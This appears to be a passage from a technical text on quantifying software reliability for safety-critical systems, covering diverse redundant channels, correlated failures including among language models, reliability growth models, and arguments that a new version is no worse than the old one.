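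The method also needs a more exact operational profile than ordinary testing does. The contest programs came without one, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small inputs were the most common. DiSE also treats inputs as independent, but some, such as temperature and pressure in a reactor, are not. The bound is also proportional to w, so an error in w changes it by the same factor. If 1% of inputs in real use fall in the unproved region instead of 0.1%, the same three million clean runs support a bound of 10⁻⁸, ten times weaker than the assessor claimed.

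## Counting on a second, independent component

An assessor who cannot show that one program meets a strict target may be able to show that two together do. Suppose the reactor has two shutdown channels, A and B, each with its own sensors and software, and either can trip the reactor alone. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system, and it fails on a demand only if both channels fail. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, the pair has a pfd of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The assessor would then need about 4,600 failure-free tests of each channel, instead of 4.6 million of the pair.

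Multiplying the failure probabilities of A and B is valid only if A's failure on a demand leaves B's chance of failing on that demand unchanged. Engineers can often defend this assumption for physical breakdowns. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, find it reasonable for computers with separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. But two programming teams working separately can make the same mistake, so their programs can fail on the same demands.

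### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

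Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures, given their failure counts, would have been 0.3.

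About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute such faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and accepted that N-version programming, in which several versions run in parallel and the majority answer wins, might still be useful. In a 1990 reply to critics, which Daniels and Tudor quote, they called claims of ultra-high reliability from voting "unproven hypotheses". Hatton calculated in 1997, from the same experiment, that three versions with voting were still 5 to 9 times better on average than a single version typical of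 the time. He concluded that voting was worth its cost where failures are expensive. Daniels and Tudor would like to see the calculation repeated on more data.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, show how much such a factor varies. Over all 27 programs, voting in groups of three cut the average failure probability from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 19. With independent failures, the factor would have been several hundred. It drops to 7 without the four worst programs and rises to 92 without the 15 worst. In another experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor failures, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable. An assessor therefore can't apply an average gain from past experiments to a particular set of programs.

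### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write from one specification. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. A program picked at random then has an expected pfd equal to the mean difficulty over the operational profile:

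E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On one particular demand x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²].

The variance of the difficulty is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², by definition, so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. In practice some demands are harder than others, so programs written independently will, on average, fail together more often than the squared mean suggests.

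Suppose 1% of the reactor's demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and no program fails on the rest. Each version then has an expected pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Both versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent. This is because channel A fails only on the hard demands, and channel B fails on those one time in ten.

The second version still reduces the system's pfd by a factor of ten. A majority vote among three versions helps less. On a hard demand, at least two of the three fail with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028, so the voted set has a pfd of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. On any demand where more than half of all possible programs fail, voting makes failure more likely, because the majority is usually wrong.

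### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller, in 1989, let the teams use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The same steps then give

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same demands are hard for both methods, but it can be zero or negative if different demands are hard for each. Suppose channel A uses pressure and has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands, while channel B uses temperature and has a difficulty of 0.1 on a different 1%. Each has an expected pfd of 10⁻³, yet they never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B, the pair fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵.

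The expected failure probability of a mixed pair is also no higher than the average for a pair built entirely by method A and a pair built entirely by method B, because θ_A × θ_B is never more than (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2.

Nobody knows the difficulty functions of a real system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, accept that a particular system may achieve independence or better, especially if its managers forced the teams to work differently, but they know of no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation before the system enters service.

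Aviation has the most experience with such designs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus flight controls had apparently never suffered a critical failure where they used diverse software. An Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, but the faulty software, which filtered sensor readings, had no diverse backup. Regulators still disagree about how much diversity to ask for. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European agency EASA will not rely on careful development alone to prevent a common fault from disabling all flight controls, while the American FAA takes a different view.

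### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which an assessor can multiply probabilities. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, whose main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. That claim might be plausible for the plant's simpler, hard-wired backup.

Let p be channel A's pfd and q the probability that channel B is imperfect, which is 1 minus its probability of perfection. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

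P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

The multiplication works because B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore gives the assessor no information about whether the next demand is hard for A. The assessor may not multiply by B's pfd instead, because B's failure on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard.

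If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the assessor is 90% sure that B is perfect, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would require 99.9% confidence that B is perfect.

The argument treats p and q as known, and in practice the assessor is unsure of both. The two doubts may also have a common cause, such as a misunderstanding of the plant. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound. The third is the probability C of a shared mistake, in which case the assessor assumes that both channels always fail:

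P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

With C at 10⁻⁵ the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, but with C at 1% it is about 0.01, worse than the claim for channel A alone. In the last section, the assessor gave a 6% probability that the requirement leaves out something the plant needs. If the developers of both channels worked from that requirement, the 6% belongs in C and dominates the bound. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the treatment of uncertain p and q.

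A second channel also makes needless reactor trips more frequent. If each channel causes one every ten years, the pair will cause about one every five years.

### When nothing is known about the dependence

Without any knowledge of how the failures are related, the two pfds still limit the answer:

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_A, p_B).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because the two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. For two channels at 10⁻³, the pair's pfd may lie anywhere from 0 to 10⁻³, so the assessor can claim no credit for the second channel.

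Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint probability exactly, using the correlation ρ between the two channels' failures:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

The table applies this formula to two channels with a pfd of 10⁻³ each.

| Correlation between failures | pfd of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
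| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ |

A correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in most data, doubles the pfd. In the earlier example, where 1% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.1.

Testing cannot establish independence at very high reliability either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a tester who ran them for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

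The dependable approach is to test the pair as one system. About 46,000 demands on which at least one channel works will support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, however correlated the channels' failures are. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also worked out how to use each channel's separate results, but their method needs a joint prior for three unknowns (the two pfds and the probability that both channels fail), which even experts find hard to supply. Some industries instead cap the reliability that can be claimed for a redundant system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider these caps rules of thumb that may have no solid scientific basis.

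### Separately trained models

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent or the language did not remove the shared failures. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

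Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong support for the technique, but one very poor program accounts for over half of the individual failures, and voting easily removes a lone outlier. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and about 32% of the possible triples still failed, compared with 44% of single programs. The triples that failed did so on roughly 416 inputs each on average.

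Similar patterns appear when the components are the models themselves rather than ordinary programs that models wrote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models are both wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which are the ones an engineer would want to pair.

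Combining many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 failed on 1.6% of questions, whereas 15 independent models would all fail on about one question in 33,000 if each got half the questions wrong.

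Some of this agreement comes from questions with tempting wrong options, which attract many models, much as many programmers make mistakes on the same hard demand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects the agreement between two models for how attractive each question's wrong answers are. That correction helps in comparing pairs of models, but an assessor estimating a pair's failure probability has to count every shared failure, whatever its cause.

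Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. After they adjusted each model's threshold for answering "true" to a comparable level, both models accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

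Correlation adds fairly little here because the models are wrong so often that many errors would coincide anyway, but it would matter far more between reliable components. The correlation behind the 13.3% figure was about 0.25. Two components with a pfd of 10⁻³ and the same correlation would fail together on about one demand in 4,000, which is about 250 times as often as if they failed independently. It is unknown whether the correlation would be that high at a pfd of 10⁻³, so an assessor who pairs two models still has to run both on the same operational demands and count their joint failures.

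## Measuring improvement while faults are being fixed

The bounds in the earlier sections apply to a program that does not change during the test. During debugging, developers change the program after almost every failure, so each version runs too briefly to support a bound on its own. A reliability growth model pools the times between successive failures to estimate how often the latest version fails, and extends the trend to predict later failures.

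The tests still have to follow the operational profile, and time has to be measured by how much the program is used. In *Software Reliability Prediction*, Brocklehurst (1995) considers calendar time rarely suitable because it includes hours when the program is not running and cannot fail. If a program fails ten times in 100 hours of running one week and five times in 50 hours the next, the weekly count halves but the failure rate stays at one per ten hours.

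### Three models of debugging

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. They assume that the program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and that developers remove each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. While testers wait for failure number i, the developers have removed i − 1 faults, and the failure rate is

λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1).

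The wait for the next failure is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 ÷ λᵢ. A program that starts with 50 faults, each causing 0.002 failures per hour, at first fails about once every 10 hours. After 40 repairs, it fails about once every 50 hours.

Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 also assumes equal faults and perfect repairs, but the failure rate falls smoothly instead of in steps. The number of failures by time t follows a Poisson distribution with average μ(t), and the failure rate λ(t) is the slope of that curve:

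μ(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt)) and λ(t) = φN e^(−φt).

Pai (2002) points out in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that N is now the expected number of failures over unlimited time, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's N is a fixed count.

Goel and Okumoto also proposed a version of Jelinski and Moranda's model in which some repairs fail. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives its failure rate as φ(N − p(i − 1)). Setting p = 1 gives the original formula, so p acts as the share of repairs that work. The formula allows for a repair that does nothing, but not for one that adds a new fault.

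Littlewood and Verrall, in 1973, treated the effect of every repair as uncertain. The wait for failure i is still exponential, but its rate λ comes from a Gamma distribution with density proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−ψ(i)λ).

Here α is a constant and ψ(i) is usually a straight line in i. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance of running for a time t without failure is

[ψ(i) ÷ (ψ(i) + t)]^α,

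and the mean wait is ψ(i) ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1. With α = 3 and ψ(i) = 500 + 10i seconds, the mean wait is 455 seconds for the 41st failure and 905 seconds for the 131st. The program improves on average, yet the repair after the 41st failure has about a 49% chance of leaving it with a higher failure rate than before.

| Model | Size of faults | Success of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski and Moranda | All equal | Always works, and lowers the rate by φ |
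| Goel and Okumoto | All equal | Always works, and the rate falls smoothly |
| Littlewood and Verrall | Varies, with no count of faults | May help or harm, and helps on average if ψ(i) rises |

### Fitting a model to real failures

Littlewood and Strigini give the times of every tenth failure, from the 40th to the 130th, in tests of a command and control system. Suppose an assessor fits Goel and Okumoto's model after the 100th failure, at T = 42,015 seconds of execution. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of N and φ that make the observed failures most probable.

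One condition is that the curve must pass through 100 failures at time T, which gives N = 100 ÷ (1 − e^(−φT)). To find φ, the assessor takes each interval between recorded times, from s to t, and calculates the probability that a failure from the first 42,015 seconds falls in it:

(e^(−φs) − e^(−φt)) ÷ (1 − e^(−φT)).

The assessor then multiplies these probabilities, one for each failure, and finds the φ that gives the largest product. This φ is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ per second, with N about 106.6.

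| Test time, seconds | Failures observed | Failures on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6,380 | 40 | 37 |
| 10,089 | 50 | 52 |
| 12,560 | 60 | 60 |
| 16,186 | 70 | 70 |
| 20,567 | 80 | 79 |
| 29,361 | 90 | 91 |
| 42,015 | 100 | 100 |
| 49,416 | 110 | 103 |
| 56,485 | 120 | 104 |
| 74,364 | 130 | 106 |

The curve fits the first 100 failures closely but badly underestimates how many follow. It predicts fewer than seven more failures over the rest of the program's life, yet 30 more occurred in the next nine hours of execution. The fitted failure rate after the 100th failure is φ × 6.6, or one failure in about 2,300 seconds, whereas the next ten failures came 740 seconds apart on average.

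Models that treat all faults as equal typically err in this direction. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found that Jelinski and Moranda's model was too optimistic on almost every set of data they analysed. On one system, from the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimate of N equalled the number of faults already removed. This implied that the program was perfect after each repair, but it kept failing. The estimate of N can also be infinite when the data show no reliability growth, as it was for the first 150 failures on another system.

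Littlewood and Sofer attribute this optimism to early repairs, which remove the faults that cause the most failures. The true failure rate drops steeply and then flattens out, but the model fits a straight line that ends up below the true rate. They also tried a Bayesian version of the model, which averages over the possible parameter values. It predicted better on all their data sets, but it still assumed that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate, and it was still usually optimistic.

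*On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) shows that the estimates do not converge to the true values, however long the test lasts. The model allows only a finite number of failures, so testing can provide only a limited amount of information.

### Testing the predictions

Different models can give very different answers from the same data. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, proposed ways to find the best model for each program instead of looking for one that is best in general. Their approach, which Brocklehurst developed further, is to predict each failure using only the earlier ones and then compare the prediction with what happens.

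Before failure j, a model gives a probability Fⱼ(t) that the failure will come within time t. Once the failure has come, after a wait of tⱼ, the assessor calculates uⱼ = Fⱼ(tⱼ). For an exponential prediction with a mean of 2,300 seconds and an actual wait of 740 seconds,

u = 1 − e^(−740/2,300) ≈ 0.28.

If the predictions are right, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. An optimistic model produces too many small values because failures arrive earlier than it predicted. A u-plot, which graphs the share of values below each level, shows this bias.

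The same graph can correct the next prediction. Let G(u) be the share of past values below u. The recalibrated prediction is

F*(t) = G(F(t)).

The fitted model above gives a 20% chance of a failure within about 510 seconds. If half of its past values of u were below 0.2, the recalibrated chance is 50%. Since G uses only past predictions, the assessor can test the recalibrated model on later failures just as they would the original.

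Recalibration works only if the bias is steady. A model that is optimistic early and pessimistic later may have a perfect u-plot because the two errors cancel. To detect this, Brocklehurst converts each u to x = −ln(1 − u) and plots the running total of x, as a share of the final total, in the order the failures happened. This "y-plot" is nearly straight when the predictions are good and bends when the model has missed the trend.

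A model can pass both checks and still make erratic individual predictions. The prequential likelihood ratio compares two models directly. To calculate it, the assessor multiplies the probability densities that each model gave to the waits that actually occurred, then divides one model's product by the other's. An exponential prediction with mean m gives a wait of t the density e^(−t/m) ÷ m.

After the 100th failure, the growth model that Littlewood and Strigini used predicted a mean time to the next failure of 776 seconds, while the fit above predicted 2,300 seconds. The next ten failures took 7,401 seconds in total. If we treat both models as exponential and hold their means fixed over those ten failures, the likelihood ratio favours the growth model by about 90 to 1. In practice, the assessor would update both models after every failure.

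Brocklehurst recommends running several simple models, recalibrating each, and using whichever has the best record so far. Which model is best often changes as failures accumulate, so she automated the choice. On her data sets, the automatic choice was about as accurate as any single model. Nobody needs to know the right model beforehand, but the method needs enough failures to build up a record.

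There is still little evidence for these methods. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the u-plot "an idea in waiting" until somebody validates it on larger data sets. He hopes to get the data from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program vast numbers of generated inputs, but the researchers he has asked recorded little that would help. In the same exchange, Littlewood agrees that published data are scarce and adds that new growth models have long improved accuracy only very slightly.

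### Why later repairs bring less

Even an accurate model runs into diminishing returns. The table shows four of Littlewood and Strigini's ten estimates for the command and control system.

| Failures so far | Test time, seconds | Estimated mean time to next failure, seconds | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
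| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of execution, the program still failed about every 18 minutes, so total test time was about 70 times the mean time to failure. Even if that ratio stopped rising, reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours would take 700,000 hours of testing, or about 80 years.

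Faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Suppose one fault causes a failure every ten hours on average and another every 10,000 hours. After 100 hours of testing, the first has almost certainly caused a failure, but there is a 99% chance that the second has not. Removing the first lowers the failure rate by 0.1 per hour. The second takes far longer to find, and removing it lowers the rate by only 0.0001 per hour. The rarest faults in Adams's IBM data are extreme examples of the second kind.

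Bishop and Bloomfield turned this reasoning into a worst-case bound, which Pai sets out. A fault with failure rate λ escapes detection for a time t with probability e^(−λt), so on average it still contributes λe^(−λt) to the program's failure rate. That product is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1 ÷ (et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

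N ÷ (et).

With 100 initial faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻³ failures per hour. Doubling the time only halves the bound. It does not depend on how the faults differ in size, but it requires perfect repairs, a stable operational profile and a trustworthy upper limit on the number of initial faults.

### Extrapolating to the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could reach ultra-high reliability sooner than plain testing. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan on six programs. In one of them, called A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first fault to 0.00077 at the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms gives the probability at fault i as

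e^(0.2358 − 1.415i),

so each repair divides it by about four.

The target was again a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that allows 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, the program meets the target once developers have removed 23 faults. The 23rd has a failure probability of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so finding it would take an average of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ tests, or about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

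Six points are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, and most of A1's improvement came from its first two repairs, but the conclusion hardly depends on the slope of the line. At the target rate, a program fails once every 1.14 million years on average. In the six programs, the last fault that developers must remove causes failures only 1.7 to 25 times as often, so finding it would still take tens of thousands of years at best. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that acts once a minute and that testers can run 1,000 times faster than real time. In that case, finding A1's last necessary fault would still take 42 years.

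### Counting the faults that remain

Developers often track how many faults they have found and use a model to estimate how many are left. Littlewood and Sofer saw these estimates swing between zero and infinity on real data. Even a correct count would not give the failure rate, because faults differ so much in how often they cause failures. New fault reports may also fall only because people are testing less.

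The Space Shuttle's software managers did use such a count. According to Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, they wanted the predicted number of remaining failures to be below one before a release flew. In his example, one release met that condition after nearly five years of continuous execution (57 periods of 30 days). He too found that further testing eventually brought only marginal gains.

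Even when the expected number of remaining failures is below one, a failure can still be likely. If the number of remaining failures follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.9, there is a 59% chance of at least one. Schneidewind therefore also required the predicted time to the next failure to exceed the length of the mission. Both predictions assume that developers remove every fault that causes a failure. He presents them as an aid to use alongside inspections, reviews and judgement.

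### What the last fix may have done

Littlewood considers uncertainty about the last repair the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software. Most models assume that repairs work, or average the effects of bad repairs over a long series. But the program that goes into service contains one particular last repair, and earlier failures do not show whether it was sound. That repair could have done any amount of damage. For example, a developer who corrects a late trip at low pressure might disable the trip at high pressure.

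Suppose a growth model puts the reactor software's pfd at 10⁻⁴, and past records suggest that one repair in 50 adds a fault that makes the program fail on one demand in ten. The expected pfd after the repair is

0.98 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻³,

about twenty times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 2% chance of a bad repair.

A run of clean demands after the repair quickly removes this kind of doubt. A program that fails on one demand in ten would pass 100 demands in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts, so 100 clean demands bring the expected pfd back to about 10⁻⁴. A smaller increase in the pfd takes much longer to rule out. If the bad repair raised the pfd only to 10⁻³, 100 clean demands would lower the probability that the repair was bad only from 2% to 1.8%, and 4,603 would lower it to about 0.03%.

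These figures rely on a guess about how often repairs go wrong and how badly. Littlewood's cautious alternative is to restart the count of clean demands after the last repair, as Tal and colleagues do. The assessor then needs all 4,603, however steadily the program improved beforehand. The growth model can still help developers decide when the program is good enough to start that test.

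## Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one

Restarting the count after every change is safe, but it ignores the old version's record. If a team makes one small correction to software that has run for ten years without a failure, most engineers would expect the new version to do about as well. To justify fewer tests on that basis, an assessor has to compare the two versions directly or argue that the old record still applies.

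### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose the old version has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the developers think the new version halves it. A tester runs each version on the same number of random demands and counts the failures. About half of the failures should come from the new version if the two are equally reliable, and about a third if the new one fails half as often.

The tester needs enough failures to tell a third from a half. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of announcing an improvement that does not exist (95% one-sided confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (80% power). The usual approximation gives

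[(1.645 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.842 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 54 failures,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that match those two risks. The two versions together produce 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, so 54 failures take about 360,000 demands for each version. On one reactor simulator that is about nine months per version.

The tester would then announce an improvement if no more than 20 of the 54 failures came from the new version. This result would show that the new version fails less often, but not that it fails half as often. Larger improvements are much easier to detect. Detecting a tenfold improvement takes about eight failures, or 73,000 demands on each version, while detecting a 10% improvement takes about 2,200 failures, or 12 million demands on each version.

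No test can show that a new version is exactly "no worse" than the old one, so the tester has to choose a margin, such as ruling out that the new version fails twice as often. If both versions in fact have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, this takes about 52 failures in total, or about 260,000 demands on each version, at the same confidence and power.

Running both versions on the same demands can reduce these numbers. The tester counts only the demands on which one version fails and the other works, because the rest do not show which is better. Suppose the developers repaired half of the old version's failures and changed nothing else. Every counted demand then favours the new version. If the versions were equally good, five counted demands would all favour the new one only one time in 32, so five are enough for 95% confidence. Running about 134,000 demands gives an 80% chance of seeing at least five that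 count. The saving depends on how much the versions' failures overlap, and there is none if they fail on entirely different demands.

Safety software usually passes every test, so running the old and new versions on the same demands usually shows no difference between them. Suppose both pass the same 30,000 demands. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the new version fails where the old one works on fewer than one demand in 10,000. But the new version's results alone show, with the same confidence, that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴, so running the old version has added nothing. The results are equally consistent with the new version being ten times worse than the old one or ten times better.

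### Rules that carry the old record forward

Several industries therefore argue that the old record still counts. The strictest rule is the "proven in use" condition in IEC 61508, which accepts past experience only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think one could reasonably call this too harsh. A small change can ruin a program's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though a little less so, and it is hard to say how much less. The strict rule still protects against cases like the hidden maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood described, where one unfamiliar input was enough to make past experience misleading.

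Popov (2013), in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, considers an old system in which engineers replace only one part, using a new two-channel component such as a smart sensor. The old record still describes the part that stays, and the new component may have a good record from other sites. The two records are hard to combine because, with four components that can each work or fail, a demand has 16 possible outcomes, and the assessor needs a joint prior for 15 unknown probabilities. Popov instead divides the system into simpler overlapping views and uses the detailed ones to correct the coarse ones. On invented examples, the corrected predictions were often, but not always, more accurate.

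France has a more flexible rule, "globally at least equivalent", or GAME from its French initials. It requires the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and other people to be at least equivalent to what existed before. A 2003 decree on guided public transport applied the rule to every new system and every modification of an existing one, according to STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. A 2017 decree now contains the rule for urban lines, as STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains. For main-line railways, Littlewood and colleagues cite a 2012 order. A later order repealed much of it and left about 50 articles in force, according to *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021* (2022), a guide from the French rail safety agency. The guide has a separate chapter on the equivalence rule.

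The rule now covers driverless road transport too. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) extends its guidance from passenger services to freight. The operator may compare the new system with the existing level of safety or with comparable systems, taking into account current good practice and experience with those systems. If no comparable system exists, a dedicated safety study can replace the comparison.

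In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get simplified approval by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised to find that nobody had formally defined such notions or worked out what they imply for an assessment. Assessors often either reuse the whole old record or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026).

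### What confidence in "no worse" is worth

Littlewood and colleagues' 2020 model puts numbers on the judgement, using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case method described earlier. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The two doubts add up to at most 11%, so there is at least an 89% chance that both beliefs are true and the new pfd is at most 0.001. In the other 11%, the worst case is a program that always fails. Before any testing,

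expected pfd ≤ 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

Failure-free tests of the new version soon rule out a program that always fails, and the bound drops as shown in the table. The last column gives the expected pfd under a flat prior, which uses no evidence from the old version.

| Clean demands on the new version | Worst case, old pfd at most 0.001 | Worst case, old version also 50% likely to be perfect | Flat prior |
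|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 | 0.00010 |

In the second column, the old record helps a great deal over the first few tests, then stops helping. The bound cannot fall below 0.001, however many demands the new version handles, because in the worst case the old pfd is exactly 0.001 and the new one equals it. The flat prior has no such floor, but only because it assigns some probability to much lower values, and the assessor may have no evidence for those.

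To get below the floor, the assessor has to say how much better than 0.001 the old version might be. In the third column, the assessor also has a 50% belief that the old version is perfect. A version that is no worse than a perfect one is also perfect, so with 90% confidence in "no worse", there is at least a 40% chance that both are perfect. Every clean demand makes that more likely. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst case is 0.000037. Raising the belief in perfection from 50% to 95% lowers it to 0.0000061. The assessor still has to justify that belief, and Littlewood and colleagues call the best way to do so an open question.

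### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose the assessor has a full probability distribution for the old version's pfd and is certain that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues show that using this distribution as the prior for the new version can be optimistic after the new version passes tests without failure. Before testing, it is cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

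Suppose an old version has a 90% chance of having a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and a 10% chance of having a pfd of 10⁻². If the developers' changes leave the pfd the same when it is 10⁻⁵ and improve it to 10⁻³ when it is 10⁻², the new version is certainly no worse.

| Expected pfd | Old distribution reused | True distribution after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
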